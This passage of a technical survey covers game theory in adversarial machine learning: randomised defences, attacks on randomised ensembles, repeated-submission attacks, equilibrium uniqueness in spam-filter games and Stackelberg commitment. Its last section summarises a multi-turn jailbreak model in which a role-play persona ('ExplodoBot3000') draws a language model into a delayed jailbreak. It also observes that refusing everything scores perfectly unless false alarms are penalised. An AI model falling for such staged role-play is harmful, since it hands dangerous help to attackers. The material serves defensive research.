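With three classes, the defender may need to randomise even if it can use any classifier and alterations carry no penalty. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) proved in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* that the duality gap is zero if the defender can use any randomised classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that the same paper contains an example in which every deterministic classifier is strictly worse than the best randomised one.

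For example, suppose three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker's budget is 0.55. The attacker can move any two inputs to the midpoint of the side between them, but can't move all three to the same point, because even the centre is 0.577 from each corner.

A deterministic classifier is safe on an input only if it answers correctly everywhere the attacker can move that input. Since any two inputs can reach the same point, it can be safe on only one of the three inputs, and its worst-case risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can lower this to 1/2 by choosing each of the two possible classes with probability 1/2 wherever two inputs can meet. The attacker also has to randomise to guarantee a risk of 1/2. A deterministic attack can bring only one pair together, so a defender who knows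 the attack can reduce the risk to 1/3. If the attacker sends each input to each of its two meeting points half the time, the risk is 1/2 whatever the defender does.

Two classes can't produce this triangle, because two of the three inputs would share a label and the defender could protect both. In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used graph theory to identify three structural conditions that are necessary for randomising to help when the data consist of separate points. They also constructed several distributions where randomising significantly reduces the lowest possible risk. It is still unclear how often real images meet these conditions.

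*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives a three-class example in which the attacker can move all three inputs to a single point. The inputs are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, and the attacker's budget is 1. The attacker's only optimal strategy is to move every input to (0, 0). The paper's robust classifier predicts each class with probability 1/3 at that point, so the risk is 2/3.

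A robust classifier need not give this answer at (0, 0), although they state that every one must. A classifier that answers class 1 everywhere within distance 1 of (0, 1) protects the first input completely and, at worst, gets the other two wrong. Its risk is also 2/3, so the even answer belongs to only one of several equilibria, and randomising does not lower the defender's risk here.

The example shows that the equilibrium risk can be very sensitive to the data. If the third input moves even slightly to the left, it can no longer reach the others, and the risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3. Kim and Kwon therefore replace the hard budget with a cost that rises smoothly with distance. With this cost, they prove that as the data distribution approaches a limit, some sequence of equilibria approaches an equilibrium for that limit.

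### A gain that disappeared under a better attack

The first experiments on image classifiers looked promising. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues built a mixture of two networks with a method called Boosted Adversarial Training. They trained the first network adversarially, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained the second network on those examples in the ordinary way. The mixture used the first network 80% of the time.

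On CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy was 0.55 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. The mixture was slightly less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. The attack was adaptive in that it followed the gradient of the loss averaged over the mixture's two networks, using their exact probabilities.

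Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain in 2021. They trained a mixture of up to four networks against attacks on the current mixture, adjusting each network's probability during training. The mixture beat ordinary adversarial training by more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They reported the better of two runs and thought it difficult to draw precise conclusions.

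Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the adaptive PGD attack has a basic flaw. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the average loss points along a weighted average of the directions that would fool each member. The attack may therefore target a classifier that isn't in the mixture.

Suppose an input is 0.9 from the decision boundary of each of two classifiers, the boundaries meet at a right angle, and the budget is 1. Moving straight towards either boundary fools one classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time if the defender is equally likely to use either. Moving diagonally brings the input only 0.71 closer to each boundary, so it fools neither classifier. An evaluator who used only the diagonal attack would conclude that the mixture was perfectly robust on this input.

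Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each classifier, it searches for a change to the input that fools that classifier and combines this with the change found so far. It keeps the combined change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For two-class linear classifiers, they prove that ARC always finds a successful attack if one exists and every classifier in the mixture labels the unaltered input correctly, a guarantee that adaptive PGD lacks.

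They then trained new mixtures with the method of Pinot and colleagues and attacked them both ways. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255:

| Network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
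| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The apparent gain of 15 points for ResNet-20 became a loss of 5. The mixtures also did worse than single networks on three other image datasets, including ImageNet. Giving adaptive PGD ten random restarts slightly raised the mixture's measured accuracy instead of lowering it, because the perturbation with the highest average loss does not necessarily cause the most errors.

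The probabilities in these mixtures also resulted from the weak attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag chose them with adaptive PGD, as Pinot and colleagues had done, and found it best to use the first network about 90% of the time. Under ARC, it was best to use only the first network. If the second network failed on every attacked image, a 90% mixture would have an accuracy of about 41%, close to the accuracy measured for ResNet-20 under ARC. The second network therefore seems to have contributed almost nothing.

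These results remove most of the experimental evidence that mixing helps. They don't refute the minimax theorem, which guarantees only that the best mixture is at least as good as the best single classifier. Nor do they refute the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because ARC incurs no penalty for altering images. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing training methods for mixtures, including that of Meunier and colleagues, were inadequate.

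Mixtures still have the practical advantage that the defender runs only one network per image, while a vote requires running them all. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived conditions under which mixtures are useful and proposed a new method for training them.

### Randomising in deployment

Randomising helps the defender only if the attacker can't see or influence the draw. The defender therefore has to make a fresh draw for each input, using a random number generator that the attacker can't predict. The theory also uses average error, which is the wrong measure if the attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once.

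An attacker can resubmit the same altered input to a randomised classifier until it makes a mistake. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the Nag Factor. If the classifier labels the input correctly with probability p, it labels all N submissions correctly with probability p^N. An alteration that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99.5% chance in fifty. The attacker doesn't need to learn anything about the classifier or improve the alteration. Resubmitting an input to a deterministic classifier doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier gives the same answer every time.

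They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that uses the same noise for every prediction. Under repeated submissions of CIFAR-10 images, the randomised version was less robust at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 used in the original work on the defence.

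Removing the randomness usually reduced robustness against a single attempt only slightly. With about five or more noisy copies, PGD succeeded equally often against both versions of smoothing. A second defence, which adds noise and then refines the image with a trained model, also performed almost identically with fixed noise.

The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns matched the randomised version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal, which is deterministic. But the 21-point difference between fresh and fixed noise is large, and it is hard to tell whether fresh noise makes successful alterations rarer or just harder for a gradient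 attack to find.

They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a deterministic version alongside any randomised defence. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for making noise-based classifiers deterministic while keeping their performance. However, if the noise is fixed, an attacker may know it in advance, and randomised smoothing then loses its mathematical guarantee of robustness.

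The value of mixing depends partly on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign may have one chance to fool a passing car, so halving the success rate really helps the defender. But a spammer who can send the same message a thousand times will eventually get it past any filter that sometimes lets it through.

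## One equilibrium or many

Some games have more than one equilibrium, so the defender and the attacker may compute different ones. If they do, the defender's equilibrium strategy is always still a good choice in a zero-sum game, but it may be a very bad one in a general-sum game.

### Exchanging halves in zero-sum games

Suppose (h₁, φ₁) and (h₂, φ₂) are both saddle points of the risk R. In the first pair, no attack does more damage to h₁ than φ₁, and no classifier makes fewer errors under φ₁ than h₁, so

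R(h₁, φ₂) ≤ R(h₁, φ₁) ≤ R(h₂, φ₁)

The same reasoning for the second pair gives

R(h₂, φ₁) ≤ R(h₂, φ₂) ≤ R(h₁, φ₂)

The two lines join into a chain of inequalities that starts and ends with R(h₁, φ₂), so all four risks are equal. All equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore have the same value.

The classifier from one equilibrium and the attack from the other also form an equilibrium, a property game theorists call interchangeability. No attack raises the risk of h₁ above R(h₁, φ₁), and no classifier lowers the risk under φ₂ below R(h₂, φ₂). Both values equal R(h₁, φ₂), so neither player can do better by switching away from h₁ or φ₂.

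Each player can therefore compute its own half without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026), which studies zero-sum games over the security of computer networks, finds the defender's half by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints. For the earlier choice between a word filter and a link filter, the defender would minimise v subject to

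0.2 + 0.3p ≤ v and 0.4 − 0.3p ≤ v

where p is the probability of using the word filter. The solution is the same as before, p = 1/3 and v = 0.3. The attacker solves a mirror-image problem, and any solution of one problem forms an equilibrium with any solution of the other.

### A spam game with three equilibria

The following general-sum game is invented. An email provider runs either a lenient or a strict filter. An advertiser sends either mild messages, which are open about what they sell, or aggressive ones that imitate personal email. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second:

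| | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Strict filter | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lenient filter and mild messages are best responses to each other, and so are the strict filter and aggressive messages. In either equilibrium, a player who switched alone would lose 1.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the attacker sends mild messages with probability q, the defender expects 3q from the lenient filter and 1 + q from the strict one. These payoffs are equal at q = 1/2. By the same calculation, the attacker is indifferent when the defender uses each filter half the time. At this equilibrium, each player expects a payoff of 1.5.

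The three equilibria are worth 3, 1.5 and 1 to each player, and combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another need not produce an equilibrium. A defender who expects the best equilibrium runs the lenient filter. If the attacker expects the worst one and sends aggressive messages, the defender gets 0, which is less than in any equilibrium. The zero-sum proof fails here because the two players' inequalities use different payoff functions and cannot be joined into one chain.

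Equilibria can also differ in payoff for only one player. This happens in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* when the attacker always does better by attacking and the defender does equally well whether or not it defends against the attack. The attacker's payoff is then lower in equilibria where the defender defends more often.

Some general-sum games keep part of the zero-sum structure. In the general-sum game of *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), the attacker picks a route through a network or stays out. The paper proves that any strategy the defender plays in equilibrium is also optimal in a zero-sum game where the defender's only aim is to minimize the attacker's payoff. The attacker therefore gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

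### A zero-sum game with one equilibrium classifier

The linear game of Balcan and colleagues has many equilibria, but they all contain the same classifier. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Feature i averages μᵢ in class 1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and the features are independent of each other within each class. The defender chooses the weights w to minimise the expected hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights,

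E[ max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) ] + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²)

where δ is the attacker's change to the input, at most ε per feature. The attacker tries to maximise the same quantity.

A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, which means that the attacker can erase the difference between its two class averages, and robust otherwise. In one experiment, a single robust feature matches the label 70% of the time, while 2,000 non-robust features average 0.01 in class 1 and −0.01 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε = 0.02. Adding up the non-robust features labels unaltered data almost perfectly, because the noise cancels out. But if the attacker shifts each one by 0.02 toward the other class, the sum almost always gives the wrong label.

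Balcan and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the attacker moves each robust feature towards the other class by the full ε, but moves each non-robust feature only by its own μᵢ (assuming, for simplicity, that every μᵢ is positive). In the example, the robust feature's average in class 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.38, and the averages of the weak features fall from 0.01 to 0.

A feature that averages zero in both classes only adds noise to a linear classifier's output. Because the hinge loss is convex, this noise cannot lower the expected loss, and any weight on the feature adds to the penalty. The defender's best response therefore gives the non-robust features zero weight. The robust features still have positive averages in class 1, so their weights are zero or positive. The attack is also a best response to this classifier, because it pushes every feature with a positive weight as far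 as the budget allows, and its changes to the other features don't affect the loss.

They then prove that the classifier in every equilibrium ignores the non-robust features. Suppose an equilibrium classifier gives some non-robust feature i a weight wᵢ other than zero. For a given input, let A be the highest value that 1 − y w·(x + δ) can reach if feature i is left out, and let B be the most that feature i can add:

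B = ε|wᵢ| − y wᵢxᵢ

The equilibrium attack is a best response, so the loss with the feature is max(0, A + B). If the defender drops the feature and the attack stays the same, the loss is at most max(0, A). Dropping the feature therefore reduces the loss by at least B when A is zero or more, and never increases it when A is negative.

The average of B is at least |wᵢ|(ε − |μᵢ|), which is not negative for a non-robust feature. The sign of A depends only on the other features, which are independent of feature i, so the average saving is not negative either. Dropping the feature also reduces the penalty, so the defender would do better without it, and the original pair was not an equilibrium.

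Because the equilibria are interchangeable, if u and v are the weights in two of them, both are best responses to the same attack. But each attack has only one best response, since the average of two different solutions would have a smaller penalty and no higher expected hinge loss than the two have on average, so u = v.

The attacker has other, equally good attacks. For example, for each weak feature, the attacker could shift the half of each class with the highest values by 0.02 and leave the other half unchanged. The class averages would again be zero, so the defender would still ignore these features.

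Balcan and colleagues put the formula for the best attack into the defender's objective and minimised that objective directly. The trained classifier was right 70% of the time with or without an attack, as one would expect if it relied on the robust feature.

The result depends on the classifier being linear. Suppose a feature is always 0 in class 1 and equally likely to be 1 or −1 in class −1. It averages zero in both classes, so it counts as non-robust and has no weight in equilibrium. Yet a nonlinear classifier could still use it to tell the classes apart, even against an attacker with a budget of 0.02.

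### Conditions for a single general-sum equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues argue that playing an equilibrium strategy is rational only if the players choose simultaneously, they know each other's costs and options, each minimises their own cost, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. If it has several, the players might choose strategies from different equilibria, and the resulting combination could be arbitrarily costly for both.

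In their game, the defender chooses the weights of a linear spam filter, and the attacker chooses an altered version of every training email. The attacker stands for all senders, including legitimate ones, and wants every email to get a low spam score. Each player's cost is a sum of losses plus a regulariser, which penalises large weights for the defender and large changes for the attacker. At least one equilibrium in pure strategies exists if:

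- each player's loss is convex and twice continuously differentiable in the spam score;
- each regulariser is also twice continuously differentiable and curves upwards everywhere at no less than some fixed rate;
- each player's set of possible actions is closed, bounded and convex.

Under these conditions, each player has exactly one best response to anything the other does, and it changes continuously with the other's action. Any weights the defender chooses therefore lead to one best response from the attacker, which in turn leads to one best response from the defender. Going from the original weights to the defender's new ones is a continuous map from the space of possible weights to itself, so by a classical theorem it leaves some weights unchanged. Those weights and the attacker's response to them are an equilibrium. The 0/1 loss is discontinuous and does not meet the conditions, so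 the analysis uses the logistic loss and a smoothed relative of the hinge loss.

These conditions do not rule out several equilibria. In another invented game, the defender picks a number w and the attacker a number x, both between −1 and 1. Their costs are

(a/2)w² − wx for the defender and (b/2)x² − wx for the attacker

The best responses are w = x/a and x = w/b, cut off at −1 and 1. If a = b = 2, each player picks half the other's number, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If a = b = 1/2, each player would like to double the other's number, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equilibria along with (0, 0). The equilibrium is unique exactly when ab > 1.

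Brückner and colleagues' uniqueness theorem similarly requires the product of the two players' regularisation strengths to exceed a threshold. This threshold rises with the largest possible size of the sum of the two losses' slopes. The slopes would cancel if the players' interests were exactly opposed, but on legitimate email they add up, because both sides want it delivered. Common interests therefore make several equilibria possible, as in both invented games.

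The theorem also requires the two losses to have the same curvature at every score. Finally, either both players must give each email the same weight, or the attacker's penalty for changing one email must not depend on its changes to others. For logistic regression with all emails weighted equally, the equilibrium is unique if

ρ_D ≥ 1/ρ_A

where ρ_D and ρ_A are the regularisation strengths of the defender and the attacker. The more freely the attacker can rewrite emails, the more strongly the defender has to regularise.

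The proof collects the gradients of both players' costs, suitably weighted, into one vector g. If a pair of actions a is an equilibrium, neither player can lower its cost by moving towards another pair b, so g(a)·(b − a) ≥ 0. If b is also an equilibrium, then g(b)·(a − b) ≥ 0. Adding these gives

(g(a) − g(b))·(a − b) ≤ 0

But the conditions of the theorem make this product positive for any two different pairs, so there cannot be two equilibria.

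The 2009 paper by Brückner and Scheffer had already stated a uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. Brückner and Scheffer wrote a matrix as the sum of two others, showed that the eigenvalues of both had positive real parts, and concluded that the sum had the property the proof needed. This does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has an eigenvalue of −8.

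Uniqueness is easier to prove when one player's best strategy does not depend on the other's. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) sets up a general-sum game in which one language model writes prompts and another answers them. The best way to answer a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. A regularised objective gives the defender exactly one best policy, and the attacker has only one best response to it, so the equilibrium is unique. The argument assumes that the defender can choose its answer to each prompt separately, but changing a neural network's weights to improve one answer also affects others.

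### The email experiments

Brückner and colleagues tested their theory on four collections of email, each with between 75,496 and 169,612 messages. They first checked the uniqueness condition by running two solvers from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. Every run reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the regularisation was up to four times weaker than the condition requires. When it was 8 or 16 times weaker, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. So the condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, at least on these data.

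Next they compared ordinary logistic regression with Nash logistic regression, the equilibrium version. They simulated an attacker who plays an equilibrium, because real spammers may not. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and a perfect filter scores 1.

| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Nash, attacked |
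|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter does better under attack in all four collections and worse without an attack. On the email provider's messages, its score is 0.033 lower without an attack and only 0.013 higher under attack. A defender who wants the best average score should therefore prefer it only if the chance of an attack is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, the threshold is 14%.

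A more realistic test trained the filters on old emails and applied them to later ones, which were divided into 20 consecutive periods per collection, giving 80 comparisons between each pair of methods. The equilibrium version of the support vector machine (SVM), another standard linear classifier, was significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 65 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. When it was compared with an SVM designed for a worst-case attacker who deletes up to 25 words from each spam email, the corresponding counts were 57 and 3. The advantage was slight on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months.

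These results support the argument that a zero-sum model is too pessimistic for spam. They are weaker evidence that spammers play the equilibrium, since email also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to filters. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and one solver took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

The attacker's regularisation strength was hard to estimate because changing it had almost no effect on the F-measure for the emails set aside for tuning. Brückner and colleagues therefore fixed it at values that generally worked well on those emails. The equilibrium changes to the emails at least look plausible. On the email provider's messages, the attacker in the logistic game added 22.5 words to the average spam email and deleted 31.2. It added only 0.7 words to the average legitimate email and deleted 1.0, although the model allowed it to change both kinds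 equally freely.

### When the most robust classifier is unique

Pydi and Jog proved that the evasion game has a pure equilibrium when there are two classes, there is no penalty for alterations and the defender can use essentially any classifier. Equilibria in this game are interchangeable, so every classifier with the lowest worst-case risk forms an equilibrium with every optimal attack. There are therefore as many equilibrium classifiers as there are classifiers with the lowest worst-case risk.

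Counting optimal classifiers requires care, because two of them may differ only in ways that don't affect the worst-case risk. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if the points where they disagree can be relabelled in any way without raising the worst-case risk. The optimal classifier is "unique up to degeneracy" if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

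In one of Frank's examples, 90% of inputs belong to class 1 and are spread evenly over the points at a distance of 1/4 to 1 from zero. The other 10% belong to class −1 and are spread evenly over the points within 1/4 of zero. If the attacker has a budget of 0.2, answering 1 everywhere is optimal and has a worst-case risk of 10%. The defender can relabel any points within 0.05 of zero without changing this risk, because the attacker can't move any class 1 input into that region and can move every class −1 input out of it. However, relabelling all of those points as class −1 cuts the error without an attack from 10% to 8%.

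*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) restates a test for uniqueness from the earlier paper. If the data have a probability density, the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, under some optimal attack, the points where both classes are equally likely have total probability zero.

The bell curves with averages at −1 and 1 illustrate the test. With a budget below 1, the optimal attack shifts the curves towards each other. The classes are then equally likely only at 0, and since a single point has zero probability, the best classifier is unique. With a budget of 1, the attacker can make the two curves coincide. Answering 1 everywhere and answering −1 everywhere are then both optimal, although they disagree on every input.

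Uniqueness can also fail for every positive budget. In another of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. An input belongs to class 1 with probability 3/4 if it is right of 0 and 1/4 if it is left of 0. Without an attack, the best threshold is 0. With a budget of 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 has a worst-case risk of 40%, because moving the threshold to the right within this range exposes as many class 1 inputs to attack as it protects from class −1. These thresholds are not equivalent, because labelling the points between them in fine alternating stripes would let the attacker cause errors on both classes there.

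The error on unaltered inputs is 25% with the threshold at 0 and 30% with it at either end, so a defender should choose 0. Frank points out that choosing carefully among equally robust classifiers can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that usually comes with robustness. The choice matters less when the budget is small. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the distance between the boundary of any optimal classifier and the boundary that is best without an attack is, at least locally, at most proportional to the budget.

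Uniqueness also affects whether training works. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, for data with a density, minimising the worst case of a standard convex surrogate loss is guaranteed to minimise the worst-case error if and only if the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

Frank's 2025 paper describes a case where minimising the worst-case surrogate loss does not minimise the worst-case error. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so the attacker can move any input to the centre. The classifier's score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. As n grows, its worst-case surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value. But the attacker can always move class 1 inputs to the centre and class −1 inputs away from it, so the worst-case error stays at 100%. Giving every input the same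 label would reduce it to 50%.

### Choosing among equilibria

In a general-sum game, the choice depends on what each player expects of the other. In the invented spam game, both players prefer the equilibrium with the lenient filter and mild messages, which gives each a reason to expect it. But the lenient filter is the better choice only if the defender thinks the probability of mild messages is above 50%. If the defender puts it at 80%, the lenient filter is worth 2.4 and the strict filter 1.8. At 40%, the lenient filter is worth 1.2 and the strict filter 1.4.

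A defender who doesn't know what to expect can choose the strict filter, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. An attacker who reasons the same way will send aggressive messages, which also guarantee at least 1, so two cautious players end up in the worst equilibrium. Past behaviour can keep them there. If the filter has been strict for years, advertisers have learned to send aggressive messages, and a provider that relaxes it gets 0 until the advertisers change their messages.

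*Beyond Best Response* (2026) examines security games in which the defender commits to a randomised strategy that leaves several targets equally attractive to the attacker. The usual solution makes the risky assumption that the attacker will pick the one that is best for the defender. In one game, nine targets were tied, and the defender's payoff from an attack ranged from −91.7 to −63.1, depending on the target. If the attacker spread its choices over all nine, the defender's payoff was about 17 points lower than planned. In another game, the shortfall was only about half a point.

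The players in the spam game could avoid the worst equilibrium if the provider could prove, before the advertiser wrote anything, that its filter was lenient and would stay lenient. The advertiser's best response would then be to send mild messages, and both players would get a payoff of 3.

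## Who moves first and what each side knows

Nash equilibrium assumes that both sides choose at the same time, but spammers can send test messages to a deployed filter to see which get through, and attackers can often query an image classifier before they attack it. In these cases, the defender effectively chooses first and the attacker responds.

Game theorists call the player who chooses first the leader and the other the follower. When the defender leads, a Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a classifier h* and a rule φ* that gives the attacker's response to every classifier, such that

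φ*(h) is in BR(h) for every allowed h

u_D(h*, φ*(h*)) ≥ u_D(h, φ*(h)) for every allowed h

In a Nash equilibrium, the defender compares classifiers against one fixed attack. A Stackelberg leader compares them against the attack that each would provoke.

### Robust training and the order of moves

In the zero-sum evasion game, the attacker responds to h with the attack that maximises its risk. The defender therefore solves the min-max problem introduced earlier, which is the usual objective of robust training. Researchers who train a network this way are looking for the defender's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium, whether or not the game has a Nash equilibrium.

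Meunier and colleagues rank the risks that result from different orders of play when both sides choose as well as they can:

attacker commits first ≤ defender commits to a mixture ≤ defender commits to one model

The left inequality is weak duality, and the right one holds because a single model is a special case of a mixture. In the three-point example, the risk is 3/4 if the attacker commits to an even mixture of left and right, 3/4 if the defender commits to an even mixture of f₁ and f₂, and 1 if the defender commits to either classifier alone.

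The first two values are equal because the duality gap is zero when both sides can randomise.

When the gap is zero and both sides can reach their optimum, the defender's Stackelberg strategies are the same as its Nash strategies, but the attacker's may differ. Once the defender has committed to the even mixture, always moving class −1 left is a best response for the attacker, so these two strategies form a Stackelberg equilibrium. They are not a Nash equilibrium, because a defender who could still change strategy would switch to f₂ and cut the risk to 1/2.

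When the gap is positive, the Nash and Stackelberg concepts lead to different results. If the defender must deploy either f₁ or f₂, the game has no Nash equilibrium, but f₁ and the best attack on it form a Stackelberg equilibrium with a risk of 1.

### The value of commitment

Leading never helps in a zero-sum game, but it can help in a general-sum one. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a player who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, unless the payoffs happen to produce ties. The leader can commit to its Nash strategy, and may do better with another.

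In the poisoning game between vehicles, for example, suppose again that an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 if undefended and 0.2 if defended, that attacking costs 0.3, and that defending costs 0.1. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker attacks 25% of the time, the defender defends 75% of the time, and the defender's expected loss is 0.15. If the defender instead commits to defending slightly more than 75% of the time, and the attacker knows this, the attacker does better by not attacking. The defender then loses only the cost of defending, about 0.075 on average, which is about half its loss in equilibrium.

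*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that if the best commitment is a pure strategy, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best response, again assuming no ties. To see why, suppose the leader had a better reply to the follower's response. Committing to play that reply with a small probability would raise the leader's payoff without changing the follower's response, so the original commitment would not have been the best. The lenient filter in the invented spam game is a commitment of this kind.

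A commitment works only if it is visible and binding. Once the attacker stays away, the vehicle defender can save 0.075 by switching the defence off, so an attacker who expects this has no reason to stay away.

### Weaker conditions for existence

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the conditions for the two equilibria in one robust-learning problem. The attacker starts from the training data and chooses a new data distribution. The problem limits the average distance the attacker moves the data, rather than the distance it moves each input. The attacker can also change the probabilities by a limited amount, which represents the error from training on a finite sample.

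A Stackelberg equilibrium provably exists if the set of model parameters is compact and the loss meets some continuity and growth conditions. In particular, the loss must never jump upwards when a sequence of parameters reaches its limit. The worst-case loss then has the same property, so it reaches its minimum on the compact set of parameters.

The theorem's guarantee of a Nash equilibrium also requires a convex parameter set and a loss that is convex in the parameters. Linear models with a logistic loss meet the condition on the loss, but neural networks generally don't. A game with a neural network could still have a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium.

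Even the weaker conditions can fail. In the earlier threshold example, the defender can approach a risk of zero but never reach it, so it has no best commitment and the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium.

### How the speed of updating decides who leads

Spam and spam filters both keep changing, so it isn't always obvious which side moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that updates more slowly is the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the defender leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, most emails of each new kind reach a filter that has already adapted to them. The spammers then lead, and they do best to choose emails that will still work after the filter has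 responded.

Some ride-sharing drivers have moved first against the pricing algorithm. They agreed to log off together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that when either the defender or its opponent adapts much more slowly than the other, repeated play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. The proof assumes, among other things, that the defender's opponent learns well enough for its average result to approach that of the best fixed choice.

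In a zero-sum game, a defender who can choose its speed should therefore retrain quickly, because following is never worse than leading. In a general-sum game, both sides may prefer the defender to follow. One of their examples is a decision-maker who predicts an outcome by linear regression, while the people it scores shift their features to raise the prediction. The following numbers apply their formulas to uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, true weights with a total length of 1, and a largest allowed shift of 2:

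| Who leads | Shift | Length of the model's weights | Rise in prediction | Loss beyond random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker leads, people take its weights as fixed and shift as far as they can. The decision-maker anticipates this and gives the features little weight. When people lead, they shift only half as far because they know a larger shift would make the decision-maker rely less on the features, and both sides end up better off. If the largest allowed shift is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

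They also prove that in a version with logistic regression, where only people in the negative class alter their features, neither side does worse when the people move first. But both models treat the people as a single player. One spammer among thousands has almost no effect on how a provider retrains its filter, so the spammer has little reason to hold back.

### A conversation as a series of commitments

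*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a multi-turn jailbreak as a game in which the defender leads in each round. After the attacker's opening prompt, the language model commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1, and any other outcome gives both 0.

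In their example, the attacker asks the model to pretend to be "ExplodoBot3000". If the model accepts, the result is a jailbreak, and if it refuses, the conversation ends safely. The model can also decline but offer a safer tip, and the attacker can then ask how ExplodoBot might explain smoke. If the model answers, the result is a delayed jailbreak.

Han and Zhu solve the game by backward induction, starting with the last round and working back. If the model would refuse the question about smoke, offering the tip is worth 0, the same as refusing at once. If it would answer, offering the tip is worth −1. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side responds optimally after every possible conversation, including those that never take place.

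They consider the full equilibrium intractable because there are too many possible prompts, so they define a local version. A conversation that has not led to a jailbreak is in local ε-equilibrium if nearby prompts succeed with an average probability of at most ε. This condition is weaker than an approximate Nash equilibrium, which limits the attacker's gain from its best alternative. If one nearby prompt in a hundred works, the average is 0.01, but an attacker who finds that prompt gains 1.

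A more basic problem is that the defender's payoff is also 0 when it refuses a harmless request. A model that refuses everything therefore plays this game perfectly. To rule that out, the payoff has to include a penalty for false alarms.

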